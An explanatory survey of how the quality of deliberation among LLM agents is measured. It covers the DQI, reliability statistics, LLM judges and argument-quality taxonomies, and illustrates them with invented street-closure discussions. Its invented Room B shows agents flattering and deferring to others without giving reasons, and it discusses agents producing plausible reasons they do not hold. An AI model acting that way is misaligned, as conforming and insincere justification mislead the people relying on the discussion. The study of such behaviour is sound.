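# Measuring the quality of deliberation among AI agents

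## What deliberation quality means, and how a measure of it is tested

Deliberation is a discussion in which participants exchange reasons about a question and may revise their positions in response. Political scientists have long studied it in parliaments, juries and citizens' assemblies, where ordinary people, usually chosen by lot, spend days discussing one public question. Researchers now also set up deliberations among AI agents. An agent here is an instance of a large language model that takes turns in a discussion, often with an assigned role or position, such as shopkeeper or sceptic. Some researchers hope that a group of agents will answer hard questions better than a single agent. Others use groups of agents to simulate a policy dispute before it begins.

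A shared answer at the end of a discussion is weak evidence that the discussion was good. Agents may agree because one of them made a convincing argument, but they may also have agreed from the start, or some may have conformed, adopting a position only because others held it. Measures of deliberation quality attempt to score a discussion in a way that distinguishes these cases.

### A typical discussion among agents

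The design in Flechtner (2026), in *The Deliberative Deficit*, is representative. Five agents discuss one topic, taken from a real citizens' assembly, over two rounds. The speaking order within a round is random, and each agent reads the full transcript so far before it writes. Before the discussion every agent fills in a questionnaire, rating a list of statements about the topic and ranking the policy options. Afterwards it receives the transcript and its own earlier answers, with a request to update them. The questionnaire prompts contain no other agent's answers, so the replies are private. (Showing an agent its old answers may anchor it to them, which would make movement look smaller than it is.)

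A room is one group of agents in one run, and a stance is the position an agent reports. Flechtner's study has 1,980 runs, covering eleven model configurations, twelve topics and three conditions, with five repeats of each combination. In one condition, the agents answer the questionnaire twice without any discussion, which shows how far their answers drift on their own.

Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates*, run up to five rounds and stop early if the agents reach consensus, meaning they all report the same stance. In every round, each agent states its stance as a number from -2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree). The agents answer independently in the first round, and from the second they see each other's previous answers, explanations and confidence. Here the stances are public, so they are part of the discussion,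 and an agent can conform to them even if it ignores every argument.

Deliberation may change participants' positions before a decision, whereas a vote counts them as they stand. In *Change for the Better?*, a study of human discussion groups, Neblo treats it as the most basic claim of deliberative theory that groups that talk should often decide differently from groups that only cast anonymous ballots. Most theorists of deliberation nonetheless accept that talk must end in a vote at some point, according to *Political Deliberation*, Myers and Mendelberg's (2013) review of the research on small groups.

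In an adversarial debate, each speaker defends a fixed side and a third party picks the winner. A debater who concedes has failed, but deliberating well includes conceding to good arguments. Dryzek and Niemeyer (2006), in *Reconciling Pluralism and Consensus as Political Ideals*, suggest that adversarial procedures such as those of Anglo-American courts may lead advocates to deny that the other side's values are legitimate. AI researchers use the word "debate" loosely. Pitre and colleagues, for example, call their discussions debates even though they prompt the agents to work towards a shared position.

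What counts as a fault in deliberation also depends on whether the question has a known answer. Researchers can check the answer to a mathematics problem against a key, but there is no key for whether a town should close a street to cars, because people who know all the facts may still weigh them differently. If one agent knows the solution to a mathematics problem, the others ought to follow it, so lopsided influence does no harm, but on a contested question the same imbalance looks like domination.

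### What good deliberation should produce

Every measure rests on some view of what deliberation is for, and political theorists disagree about that.

The view that deliberation should end in agreement is usually associated with the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas. Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues (2010), in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy*, reconstruct it from his earlier work. Participants mean what they say, justify their positions at length and give way only to the "unforced force of the better argument". This makes sense only if they presume that they could, in principle, reach a consensus. An older political argument, which Dryzek and Niemeyer trace to Rousseau, is that people who must obey a collective decision remain free if it contains only what they themselves want. Neblo defends a cautious version of the view, in which consensus is a sign of success if other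 things are equal, and researchers have to check whether they are.

Critics reply that the pursuit of unity can silence people. Dryzek and Niemeyer cite radical groups of the 1970s that decided by consensus and, by disallowing dissent, hid informal oppression behind a show of concern for everyone. Bächtiger and colleagues point out that Habermas's later political theory accepts fair bargains and compromises as legitimate outcomes, so the strict demand for consensus is an interpretation of his earlier work.

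A weaker demand is that deliberation should change minds. Neblo argues that discussion takes time and money, which are hard to justify if people make the same decision they would have made without it. Pitre and colleagues include this demand as an axiom in their framework, requiring agents to show meaningful belief change during a discussion.

The record of human politics fits this view poorly. Mackie (2006), in *Does democratic deliberation change minds?*, observes that discussion is common in democratic politics but visible changes of view are rare. He argues that a network of other attitudes holds each attitude in place, so the effects of persuasion tend to be delayed, indirect or disguised. That defence applies poorly to AI agents, because an instance ordinarily keeps nothing after its run ends, so a delayed effect could not appear.

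Myers and Mendelberg's simpler objection is that people may discuss a question carefully, learn a good deal, and find that their original preference was right, for reasons they had not known. Manipulation and prejudice can also change opinions. They therefore think a group whose opinions don't change deserves some scrutiny, but that the scrutiny should focus on its process.

Neblo argues that the case for deliberation holds only if opinions change through the mechanisms the theory describes. If people move because of social power or group pressure, more talk makes matters worse. He asked people for their opinions, put them into discussion groups five weeks later, and asked again after another five weeks. One of his hypotheses suggests how a researcher could tell the mechanisms apart. If participants attend to the arguments of people they respect, those people should sway them only where the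 discussion was good, whereas the quality of the discussion should make no difference if participants merely take cues from them.

The remaining view is that good deliberation may leave people in disagreement, provided the disagreement is reasoned. In *The Ends of Deliberation*, Niemeyer and Dryzek (2007) argue that deliberation should produce meta-consensus, a shared understanding of which considerations bear on the options, and how. People who take each other's concerns seriously should come to recognise the same relevant reasons, but they may still rank those reasons differently and reach different conclusions. Niemeyer and Dryzek also require consistency, meaning that people who agree on the reasons should tend to agree on what to do, and people who differ on what to do should be able to trace the difference to their reasons. Later researchers have developed a numerical measure of a version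 of meta-consensus.

Their example is a dispute over the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through rainforest in the far north of Australia. In 2000, a jury of twelve citizens spent four days considering five options, which ranged from sealing the road to closing it. At the start, no option was the first choice of more than four jurors. By the end, seven wanted closure, which was still far from unanimity. But the jurors came to agree that the choice had narrowed to closing the road or keeping it open in some form, and they had become less inclined to see a straight trade-off between the needs of the local community and those of the forest.

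Dryzek and Niemeyer also discuss a harder case, a dialogue on HIV policy in Colorado whose participants included gay activists and fundamentalist Christians. Neither side gave up its values, but both signed a document accepting that prevention methods must suit communities with a range of moral views, and each consented to measures it still disliked. A score that counted changed minds would not have captured most of what happened. *Conflict and Self-Interest in Deliberation* also proposes judging a discussion partly by how well it clarifies conflicts, which the group can then settle by negotiation or majority vote.

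### Reliability

Any measure of deliberation quality has to give repeatable scores. Reliability is the degree to which repeated or independent scorings of the same discussion agree. For example, two people might score a transcript using a coding manual, or one language model might score it twice. Reliability does not describe how similar repeated runs of the same setup are, because each run produces a different discussion.

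Raw agreement flatters the scorers whenever one label is very common. Suppose two raters read twenty turns and mark each as giving a full reason, a partial reason or no reason. The first uses these labels 15, 3 and 2 times, and the second 15, 5 and 0 times. They give the same label to 14 turns, an agreement of 0.70. Yet if each had scattered the same labels over the turns at random, they would still have matched fairly often. The expected rate is the sum, over the labels, of the two raters' shares multiplied together:

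(15 × 15 + 3 × 5 + 2 × 0) / (20 × 20) = 240 / 400 = 0.60

Cohen's kappa, named after the psychologist Jacob Cohen, subtracts this chance agreement and divides by the most that the raters could have gained over it:

kappa = (0.70 − 0.60) / (1 − 0.60) = 0.25

By chance alone, the raters would be expected to agree on 12 of the 20 turns. They agreed on 14, which is two of the eight further agreements that were possible, so kappa is 2/8, or 0.25. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level, so 0.25 is poor, even though the raters agreed on 70 per cent of turns. By comparison, Pitre and colleagues report a kappa of 0.73 among annotators who chose the better of two discussions. A weighted form of kappa suits ordered scales because it counts near misses as partial agreement.

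Krippendorff's alpha, named after the communication scholar Klaus Krippendorff, is 1 minus the ratio of the observed disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance. Researchers interpret it on much the same scale as kappa. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and the researcher can choose how to measure the distance between two scores. If the researcher uses squared distances, ratings of 1 and 2 add 1 to the disagreement, and ratings of 1 and -2 add 9.

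Coders can agree closely and still measure the wrong thing. Bächtiger and colleagues report kappas from 0.62 to 0.97 for coders who graded how well politicians justified their positions. But the coders only had to record whether a speaker offered evidence and linked it to a conclusion, not whether the evidence was any good. A speaker who hid a weak argument behind elaborate ones would get a high mark from every coder.

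### Four tests of validity

Validity is the degree to which a score reflects the quality it is meant to measure. No single number captures validity, so researchers assess it using several kinds of evidence.

One test of a measure is whether it covers the whole concept. *Machine Learning for Enhancing Deliberation in Online Political Discussions and Participatory Processes* (Behrendt, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes deliberation along four dimensions: rationality (people justify their positions), interactivity (they respond to each other), equality (all have the same chance to take part) and civility. A score based on politeness alone covers only civility. Flechtner's complaint applies even to a score that covers all four, because that score would still not measure whether the participants held different views to begin with.

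Another test is whether a measure agrees with other measures of the same thing. Pitre and colleagues showed annotators pairs of discussions about city planning and politics, and checked how often each score picked the discussion that the annotators preferred, where guessing would give 0.50. Scoring discussions by whether the agents had reached consensus gave 0.51 to 0.57, barely better than guessing. Ratings by a language model reached 0.56 to 0.63. An average of the paper's own process scores, which track how agents respond to and influence one another, reached 0.70 to 0.75. With sixty pairs in each domain, a proportion of this size has a standard error of about 0.06, so the process scores' lead over consensus is more certain than their lead over the language model's ratings. Some of the process scores' agreement with annotators comes from the instructions, because annotators were instructed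 to consider engagement, responsiveness and fairness of influence, which are close to the properties that those scores compute.

A score is also more trustworthy if it predicts an independent outcome, which is correctness for questions with a known answer. Using 100 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge, Pitre and colleagues found that averaged process scores had rank correlations of 0.52 to 0.57 with correctness, compared with 0.17 to 0.20 for consensus. When the majority started with a wrong answer, 74 per cent of discussions with high process scores reached the right one, compared with 40 per cent of those with low scores. Part of that difference follows almost automatically from how the score works, because a mistaken majority can hardly recover unless agents switch answers, and justified switching raises the score. The models (GPT-4o, Qwen-2.5-14b and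 Gemini-1.5-pro) are also several generations old. There is no equivalent test for contested questions, such as whether to close a street, so one has to assume that whatever helps a group find correct answers also makes for good discussion of these questions.

The last test is whether the score separates cases known to differ. Pitre and colleagues deliberately introduced faults into discussions. When they instructed agents never to change position, the engagement score, which multiplies stance change by the quality of the accompanying reasons, fell by 81 per cent. When they made the agents settle early on one view, a score for gradual convergence (a fall in the spread of stances within a room over time) fell by 76 per cent. These results show that the formulas respond to the faults they target, but they are weaker evidence of validity than they seem, since a score that counts stance changes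 must fall when nobody may change stance. A harder test would use discussions that look alike on the surface but differ in whether anyone reasoned.

### Three invented rooms

Three small, invented discussions provide such a test. In each, four agents spend three rounds discussing whether a town should close a shopping street to cars. They write their first turns without seeing one another's. At the end of every round, each agent privately reports its stance on a scale from -2 (firmly against closure) to 2 (firmly in favour).

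| | Rooms A and B: stance in rounds 1, 2, 3 | Room C: stance in rounds 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 2, 2, 2 | 2, 2, 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1, 1 |
| Agent 3 | -1, 0, 1 | -1, -1, -1 |
| Agent 4 | -2, -1, 1 | -2, -2, -2 |

In Room A, agents 3 and 4 object at the start that the shops could no longer receive deliveries. Agent 1 proposes letting vans in until ten in the morning and having them use a loading bay in the side street for the rest of the day. Agents 3 and 4 examine the plan, say that it meets their objection, and flip, meaning that they change sides. The agents converge but don't reach consensus, because agent 1 still reports a 2 and the others report a 1.

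Room B has the same numbers. The opponents of closure never explain their objections, and nobody mentions a delivery plan. The opponents praise the others' contributions as thoughtful and defer to them until they too support closure.

In Room C, no agent changes its position, but each answers the others' objections in detail. Agent 1 offers the delivery plan. Agent 4 agrees that it would work for the shops, but points out that some residents cannot walk far and need a car at the door. Agent 2 proposes permits, and agent 3 explains why permits for some would soon bring traffic back. By the third round, all four can state that they disagree about how much inconvenience to a few residents is acceptable for a safer street.

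On most accounts, Room A ranks above Room B. Those who hope for consensus or changed minds want reasons to bring them about, and Niemeyer and Dryzek expect positions to be open to change in light of reasons. But any score computed from the stances alone must give both rooms the same value.

The accounts differ on Room C. On a strict reading of Habermas, it is an unfinished discussion, however well the agents conducted it. It fails under the axiom of Pitre and colleagues, and their engagement score for it is zero whatever the quality of the arguments. Myers and Mendelberg would look at the process before calling it a failure. For Niemeyer and Dryzek it may well be a success, if the agents' differences over closure match their differences over the reasons. With AI agents, we also have to rule out the possibility that an agent keeps its position only because it is following its prompt, since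 many designs, including that of Pitre and colleagues, instruct agents to stay faithful to an assigned role.

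## Discourse-quality indices from political science

Agents report the same stances in Room A as in Room B, so only a measure that considers what they say can tell the rooms apart. Political scientists developed such a measure for parliamentary debates. *Measuring Political Deliberation* (Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues, 2003) introduced the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), which grades speeches against rules taken from Habermas. Other researchers have since adapted it to online chat, to scoring by language models and to discussions among AI agents.

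### Coding a speech

In the DQI, a speech is whatever one person says at one point in a debate. Someone who speaks three times makes three speeches, and even an interruption counts as one. Coders grade only the parts of a speech that contain a demand, meaning a proposal about what the group should or should not decide. They do not grade clarifying questions or remarks unrelated to the debate. Steenbergen and colleagues defend this restriction by pointing out that Habermas's rules concern claims about what ought to be done, and demands are such claims.

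Suppose agent 1 in Room A makes this speech in the second round:

> I still want the street closed to cars. Agent 3 is right that the shops need their deliveries. So let vans in until ten in the morning, and have them use the loading bay in the side street after that. The shops can then restock every day, and with no through traffic the street will be safer for the whole town.

The speech contains a demand, so coders grade it in all seven categories.

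| Category | Codes | This speech |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker objects to an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off; 1: normal participation | 1 |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand, or only an illustration; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more | 3 |
| Content of justification | 0: interests of particular groups; 1: neutral; 2a: the greatest good for the greatest number; 2b: help for the least advantaged | 0 and 2a |
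| Respect toward groups the policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: neither negative nor positive; 2: at least one positive statement | 1 |
| Respect toward others' demands | Same codes as for groups | 1 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0: ignored; 1: acknowledged but disparaged; 2: acknowledged neutrally; 3: acknowledged and valued | 3 |
| Constructive politics | 0: the speaker holds to a position; 1: a compromise that belongs to a different agenda; 2: a compromise that fits the current agenda | 2 |

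A justification is complete if the speaker gives a reason and makes clear how the proposal leads to it. Agent 1 does this twice, linking the van hours to the shops' stock and the closure to safety. The code does not depend on whether either claim is true. The speech gets two codes for content because it mentions both the shops and the whole town.

In the three respect categories, one positive statement outweighs any number of negative ones. If agent 1 had then called agent 3's other objections foolish, the code for counterarguments would still be 3. Steenbergen and colleagues concede that a scale weighing praise against criticism would be more precise, but found that coders could not always apply one reliably.

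### How well the first coders agreed

Two of the index's four authors, Jürg Steiner and Marco Steenbergen, tested it on a five-hour debate about women's issues in the British House of Commons in February 1998. Each coded the 56 relevant speeches independently. They made nine judgments per speech, three of them on the content of justification, and agreed on 461 of the 504 judgments, or 91.5 per cent.

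That figure is higher partly because three of the judgments were the same for every speaker. No speaker complained of an interruption, every speaker mentioned the interests of some group, and nobody offered a compromise. Without these three, the coders agreed in 293 of 336 cases, or 87 per cent.

Agreement between the coders varied by category. Kappa was 0.84 for respect toward demands but 0.62 for level of justification, where the coders disagreed on 15 of the 56 speeches. It was lowest, at 0.56, for respect toward counterarguments. Most of the agreement in that category was about whether the speaker had any counterargument to answer, and both coders thought the category applied in only five speeches. The test therefore gives little evidence about whether people can reliably grade replies to objections, which account for much of the difference between Room A and Room B.

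The two coders had also helped write the scheme, so coders who had only the manual might agree less. Even perfect agreement would not show that the scheme is valid, as Steiner, Bächtiger and colleagues (2009) acknowledge in *Conclusion and research outlook*.

### What a single score hides

Steenbergen and colleagues argued that a researcher should add up only those of the seven categories that rise and fall together in the debate at hand, because otherwise the total does not measure any one thing. They did not prescribe one formula for combining the categories. A category on which every speech gets the same code does not help distinguish the speeches, and another category may fall as the others rise.

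For speeches in the British House of Commons, Steenbergen and colleagues dropped the judgments that never varied and built an index from three parts that correlated strongly: level of justification (0 to 3), whether the speaker appealed to the common good (0 or 1), and respect toward groups (0 to 2). In the nine speeches that had codes for every kind of respect, respect toward demands correlated negatively with every other measure, at between -0.43 and -0.83. Speakers who justified their positions more fully tended to show less respect for the other side's proposals. The sample is very small, and the researchers suggested that Britain's competitive party system or the recent change of government may explain the pattern, which they expected to disappear across a wider range of debates.

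A fixed average does not capture such patterns. *From DQI to C-DQI* (Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues, 2026) rescales every category to run from 1 to 4 and takes the mean of all seven, which gives agent 1's speech a score of 3.57. Two speakers might both oppose closing the street. A deferential one might say, "I would still keep the street open, but agents 1 and 2 have argued thoughtfully, and I can see the merit of their proposal." A blunt one might say, "Keep the street open. The shops take deliveries at the front door, so closing it would leave them short of stock, and customers who drive would go to the retail park instead. Agent 1 expects more people on foot, but they would not replace the drivers."

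| Category | Deferential speech: code (rescaled) | Blunt speech: code (rescaled) |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | 1 (4) | 1 (4) |
| Level of justification | 0 (1) | 3 (4) |
| Content of justification | 1 (2.5) | 0 (1) |
| Respect toward groups | 1 (2.5) | 1 (2.5) |
| Respect toward demands | 2 (4) | 1 (2.5) |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 3 (4) | 2 (3) |
| Constructive politics | 0 (1) | 0 (1) |
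| Average | 2.71 | 2.57 |

The deferential speaker scores higher despite giving no reason at all. The blunt speaker loses points for saying who would be harmed, because an appeal to a group's interests gets a 0. The order reverses on the three-part index that Steenbergen and colleagues used for the Commons, where the blunt speech scores 4 and the deferential one scores 1. A researcher who reports only a total is therefore deciding how much politeness can make up for missing reasons. Reporting the categories separately avoids that decision.

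### Criticisms and revisions

Some of the index's weaknesses come from its parliamentary origin. Members of parliament can nearly always speak if they want to, so the participation category covers only interruptions. Steenbergen and colleagues warn that in other settings some people never get to speak, and that researchers would need to add codes for this.

A deeper problem is that Habermas requires speakers to mean what they say, but the DQI has no category for sincerity because coders would have to guess at a speaker's true preferences. With AI agents, a researcher can at least compare public speech with answers to a private questionnaire, as in Flechtner's design. But the private answers are also model outputs, and an agent's prompt may shape both the speech and the answers.

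The index also favours one style of speech. A resident who explains the harm of closure by describing her mother's trips to the doctor would probably get a 1 for justification, since an illustration alone does not count as a complete reason. Critics of Habermas make similar complaints about humour, which may open up a debate but has no place in the scheme. Bächtiger and colleagues distinguish a strict type of deliberation, built on rational argument, from a broader type that admits storytelling and rhetoric. The DQI measures the strict type. However, if the concept is widened to cover every kind of talk, it can no longer be used to distinguish good talk from bad.

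Other critics object to scoring each speech separately. Berk, Tomas-Valiente Jorda and colleagues point out in *What is a Good Conversation* that theorists regard quality as a property of whole interactions, including how people engage with one another. Only a few of the DQI's categories depend on what other speakers said.

Researchers have answered some of these criticisms by changing the codes. Lord and Tamvaki (2013), in *The politics of justification*, adapted the index for the European Parliament. Li, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection*, replaced participation with conversational engagement to assess groups of people chatting online. Such changes make the index fit its setting better, but scores from different studies become hard to compare. A score alone also does not show whether a discussion was good. Bächtiger and Lindell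 note that research has not established thresholds for high and low quality, and they propose a best-practice case as a benchmark instead.

### From human coders to machines

Human coding is slow, so researchers have looked for ways to automate it. Before language models could follow a coding manual, the usual approach was to train a separate classifier for each feature of a text. AQuA, which Maike Behrendt and colleagues published in 2024, scores single comments in online discussions in this way. It uses 20 classifiers, each a small add-on to the language model BERT, and combines their outputs in a weighted sum:

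AQuA score = w₁f₁ + w₂f₂ + … + w₂₀f₂₀

Here f is a classifier's output for one feature of the comment, and w is that feature's weight. To set the weights, Behrendt and her colleagues correlated experts' codings of each feature with lay readers' ratings of how deliberative the same comments were. A feature raises the score if lay readers associated it with good deliberation and lowers it if they associated it with bad deliberation. The developers reported that the scores matched human annotations on datasets the classifiers had not seen. Because each feature is scored separately, a researcher can see why a comment scored well, which is harder with a single overall rating. But the weights reflect what lay readers value in comments that people write online, so researchers who use AQuA to compare AI groups with human ones have to assume that the same weights suit both.

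More recent work gives the manual to an LLM judge, a language model that rates transcripts using a scoring guide. In *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale*, Bosley (2025) applied the DQI to parliamentary debates with few-shot prompting, where the prompt includes a handful of worked examples. According to Shizgal and colleagues, models using this method agreed with each other at a level comparable to the standard for human coders.

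Models may agree with one another because they share a mistake, so comparing them with people is more informative. Liu (2026) compared the two in *Scaling Deliberative-Quality Measurement with Large Language Models*, a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology. Two trained coders and a set of four models graded 200 contributions to Commons debates on public safety, in three of the DQI's categories. Liu measured agreement with Gwet's AC1, which is similar to kappa but drops less sharply when one code is very common.

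| Category | Agreement between the two human coders | Agreement between the models and the lead coder |
|---|---|---|
| Level of justification | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Respect toward groups | 0.94 | 0.89 |
| Respect toward counterarguments | 0.48 | 0.48 |

Liu had decided that the models could stand in for a second coder if these pairs of figures differed by less than 0.10. They did in every category, and the confidence intervals also fell within that limit. For counterarguments, this means only that the models agreed with a human coder about as poorly as another human did, which Liu attributes more to the wording of the manual than to the models. The thesis covers one topic in one parliament, but comparing the models with human agreement is more convincing than measuring agreement among models alone. The AC1 values are not directly comparable with the 2003 kappas, because AC1 tends to be higher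 when codes are unevenly distributed.

### Codebooks written by a model

Shizgal and colleagues also used language models to write the codebook for their score, the Computational Discourse Quality Index (C-DQI), and compared four ways of producing it. The baseline adapts the DQI itself. For the top-down codebook, Gemini 3.1 Pro derived categories from academic work on deliberation. For the bottom-up codebook, the same model derived them from ten committee transcripts from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. The researchers made three versions of the bottom-up codebook, one from an English prompt, one from a Hebrew prompt and one that was a hand-edited merger of the two. The hybrid codebook draws on both the literature and the transcripts.

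Six models then applied every codebook to 100 other Knesset transcripts, cut into segments of up to 1,500 words. A meeting's score in each category is the mean of its segments' scores, and its C-DQI is the mean of its category scores. Agreement among the models (Krippendorff's alpha) was 0.40 for the adapted DQI, 0.46 for the hybrid, 0.49 for the top-down codebook and 0.57 to 0.58 for the bottom-up ones.

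The models' ratings agreed most on decorum and much less on justification. In one bottom-up codebook, alpha for procedural decorum reached 0.83. For level of justification in the adapted DQI, it was 0.08, close to chance, whereas Steiner and Steenbergen had obtained a kappa of 0.62 in that category. The larger unit of analysis may explain part of the gap. A segment contains about fifty turns on average, and the model assigns the highest level reached anywhere in it. Most segments of a debate about a bill probably contain two complete reasons somewhere, so there would be few real differences between segments for the ratings to agree on.

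The bottom-up codebooks' higher agreement is weak evidence that they measure deliberation better, because they include categories that are easy to see in a transcript, such as decorum and the chair's control of the meeting. Level of justification appears only in codebooks that draw on theory.

Shizgal and colleagues tested the C-DQI's validity by comparing it with a proxy for deliberation quality. GPT-6-luna, which had not done the codebook scoring, rated every run of three consecutive turns as positive or negative deliberation. A meeting's proxy score was the share of positive ratings. Rank correlations between the proxy and the C-DQI ranged from 0.59 to 0.66. The top-down codebook had the highest correlation, and the adapted DQI tied for the lowest.

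Since the proxy is itself a language model's rating, these correlations partly show that language models agree with each other. To check the proxy, annotators labelled only 162 exchanges. The researchers discarded those on which two annotators disagreed, which probably removed the hardest ones, and the model matched the human label on 82 per cent of 50 held-out cases. The proxy is also given only three turns at a time. Half of all turns in these meetings are ten words or shorter, so three turns will often be too short to contain an objection and a proper answer, and the rating may depend largely on tone.

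Li and colleagues avoided long segments by scoring single messages. They put 1,173 people into 391 groups of three to discuss a policy, and an LLM judge coded each relevant message three times. Groups whose members had first talked through their own views with a chatbot scored 0.31 standard deviations higher than groups whose members had watched an unrelated video. A machine-coded DQI can therefore detect a modest difference between human groups. However, the same model, Gemma 4, served as both chatbot and judge, so it may have favoured messages that echoed its own phrasing. The researchers also checked its codes against a second model and against human judgments of 108 messages.

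### When the speakers are language models

*Towards Deliberating Agents* (2024) was an early attempt to score AI agents in this way. It introduced the LLM-Deliberation Quality Index, which combines parts of the DQI with measures designed for language models, including how believable an agent is in a simulated policy discussion. GPT-4o, now several generations old, scored 9.41 out of 10 for justified reasoning, 3.41 for asking questions and 2.43 for storytelling. *Towards Deliberating Agents* contrasts this with people, who typically tell stories well and struggle to justify their positions. The original DQI would not have measured either weakness, because its coders skip clarifying questions and it has no category for stories.

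Agents that showed more respect for others' arguments also changed their opinions more often. The study treats this as a possible weakness, since the models may be unable to accept a good objection without giving up their own position. If so, a high score for respect could partly reflect a tendency to give in.

Okuhara and Ito (2025), in *Evaluating AI Dialogue with the Discourse Quality Index*, asked whether a facilitator's personality affects the quality of a discussion. One facilitator and three participants, all running on Claude 3.5, had to agree on one meaningful way to enrich one's life. The prompt gave the facilitator a high or low level of one of the "Big Five" personality traits used in psychology, such as agreeableness or openness. That makes ten conditions, with six sessions in each according to the results, or 60 in all. (The methods section mentions only three per condition.)

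Okuhara and Ito replaced the DQI's categories with five scales from 1 to 10, for justification, respect, constructiveness, rationality and quality of participation, and averaged the five scores. The typical score for a condition was between 8.20 and 8.50. The ten conditions did not differ significantly in an overall test (Kruskal–Wallis H = 12.83 with nine degrees of freedom, reported p = 0.115). That H value corresponds to a p of about 0.17, which is also not significant.

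Okuhara and Ito then compared the high and low levels of each trait separately, and one of the five comparisons was significant. Sessions with a critical, sceptical facilitator averaged 8.40 and those with an agreeable one 8.20 (p = 0.03). They suggest that a sceptical facilitator may prompt fuller justification and keep the group from agreeing too early. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. A standard correction for five comparisons would require p below 0.01, and a one-point change on one of the five scales would produce the same difference.

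The narrow range is arguably the more important finding. Scores for respect and quality of participation were about 9 in every condition, so two of the five scales barely distinguished one discussion from another. Developers train language models to be polite and to explain themselves, and the DQI scores both habits highly. Its participation category is also constant, because agents that take turns cannot interrupt each other.

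However, the speakers may not be the only reason the scores stay at 9 on a ten-point scale. The scores still have room to rise, and the judge may simply give a 9 to anything courteous. A researcher could test this by planting a rude or unreasoned speech in a transcript and checking whether the score falls. Okuhara and Ito's design also pushed scores up, because they ran one pilot session at each of four discussion lengths and kept the length that scored best.

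Reliability is also hard to establish when scores vary so little. If two coders each mark 95 of 100 speeches as respectful but have no exceptions in common, they agree on 90 speeches, yet kappa is slightly below zero.

### Scoring the three rooms

Human coders following the original manual would rank Room A above Room B. The exchange about deliveries in Room A earns high codes for justification, counterarguments and constructive politics. The opponents in Room B give no reasons and get a 0 for justification. Many of their compliments would not count, because a turn that only praises another agent contains no demand. If an LLM judge instead grades long segments of the transcript, more of that praise counts, and averaging lets it make up for some of the missing reasons.

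Room C would score about as high as Room A on the DQI. Its agents give full reasons and accept good points from the other side, and agent 2's permits are a compromise within the agenda. Agent 4's concern for residents who cannot walk far may also count as an appeal on behalf of the least advantaged. The agents lose some points on constructive politics when they only restate their positions, but no category requires anyone to change sides. This makes the DQI fairer to Room C than the engagement score of Pitre and colleagues, which is zero whenever no agent changes sides.

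But the ranking of A above B is easy to overturn. Suppose the opponents in Room B still defer to the majority, but each adds that closure would make the street quieter, because fewer cars would pass, and the air cleaner, because there would be less exhaust. Each opponent now gives two complete justifications and earns the top code, even though neither reason has anything to do with why they opposed closure or changed their minds. Language models readily produce such reasons. An agent talking only to itself could earn the same codes, including those for respect toward counterarguments, because speakers also get credit under the manual for answering objections they merely anticipate.

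## Scoring the quality of single arguments

The DQI gives speakers credit for linking a reason to a demand, even if the reason is poor. Researchers in computational argumentation, a field that uses software to find and assess arguments in text, have tried to grade the reasons themselves. They usually take one argument out of its discussion and ask people, or a language model, how good it is.

### What makes an argument good

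Theorists since Aristotle have meant several things by a good argument. *Computational Argumentation Quality Assessment in Natural Language* (Wachsmuth, Naderi and colleagues, 2017) sorts the main theories into a taxonomy of 15 dimensions. These are overall quality, the three main dimensions below, and the 11 parts of those three.

| Main dimension | What it asks | Parts |
|---|---|---|
| Cogency (logic) | Do the premises justify the conclusion? | Acceptability, relevance and sufficiency of the premises |
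| Effectiveness (rhetoric) | Does the argument persuade its audience? | Credibility, emotional appeal, clarity, appropriateness, arrangement |
| Reasonableness (dialectic) | Does it help to resolve the issue in a way the audience can accept? | Global acceptability, global relevance, global sufficiency |

The "global" parts concern the argument's place in the wider dispute. For example, an argument has global sufficiency if it rebuts the objections its author could have anticipated.

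Agent 1's main argument in Room A can illustrate cogency. The agent argues that the shops can still get their deliveries once the street is closed, because vans can come in until ten and use the loading bay in the side street after that.

The premises are acceptable if it is rational to believe them. The town can set the hours for vans, but the loading bay may be too small or already full. An annotator who reads only this speech has to assume the bay is adequate, although Agents 3 and 4 examine the plan in the discussion. Both premises are relevant because they concern how goods reach the shops. They are also sufficient for the conclusion about deliveries, unless some lorries cannot get into the side street. They are not sufficient for the broader conclusion that the town should close the street, because they leave out residents who need to drive to their door. An annotator therefore has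 to decide what the conclusion is before judging sufficiency, and speakers often leave it unstated.

The argument was effective in Room A, where two opponents changed sides, but it might not persuade a shopkeeper who distrusts the council. It scores well on reasonableness because it answers the objection that was holding up the discussion.

To try out the taxonomy, Wachsmuth and colleagues took 320 short texts from online debate portals, ten for each side of 16 issues, such as whether to ban plastic water bottles. Three annotators scored every text on every dimension from 1 (low) to 3 (high), and all three accepted 304 as arguments. In an earlier trial with simpler guidelines, seven of the researchers scored 20 comments, and their agreement, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was at most 0.22 on any dimension.

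The new guidelines helped, but less than the published figures imply, because for each dimension the paper gives alpha only for the two annotators who agreed most. These values range from 0.26 for emotional appeal to 0.51 for overall quality. Mirzakhmedova, Gohsen and colleagues (2024), in *Are Large Language Models Reliable Argument Quality Annotators?*, calculated alpha for all three annotators and got values from 0.17 for appropriateness and global sufficiency to 0.45 for reasonableness.

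Wachsmuth and colleagues also report that at least two of the three annotators gave the same score in 87.5 to 98 per cent of cases, depending on the dimension. Three people picking scores at random would do so 78 per cent of the time, so this agreement is weaker than it looks. Global sufficiency has the highest figure, 98 per cent, but one of the lowest alphas. People who post on debate portals rarely rebut the other side, so about three quarters of the texts got a majority score of 1 on that dimension, and only one got a 3.

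The main dimensions are also positively correlated, with a correlation of 0.81 between cogency and effectiveness. This fits the theory, in which good logic helps to persuade. But the same correlation would appear if annotators formed one general impression of a text and let it influence every score.

### Rating arguments one at a time

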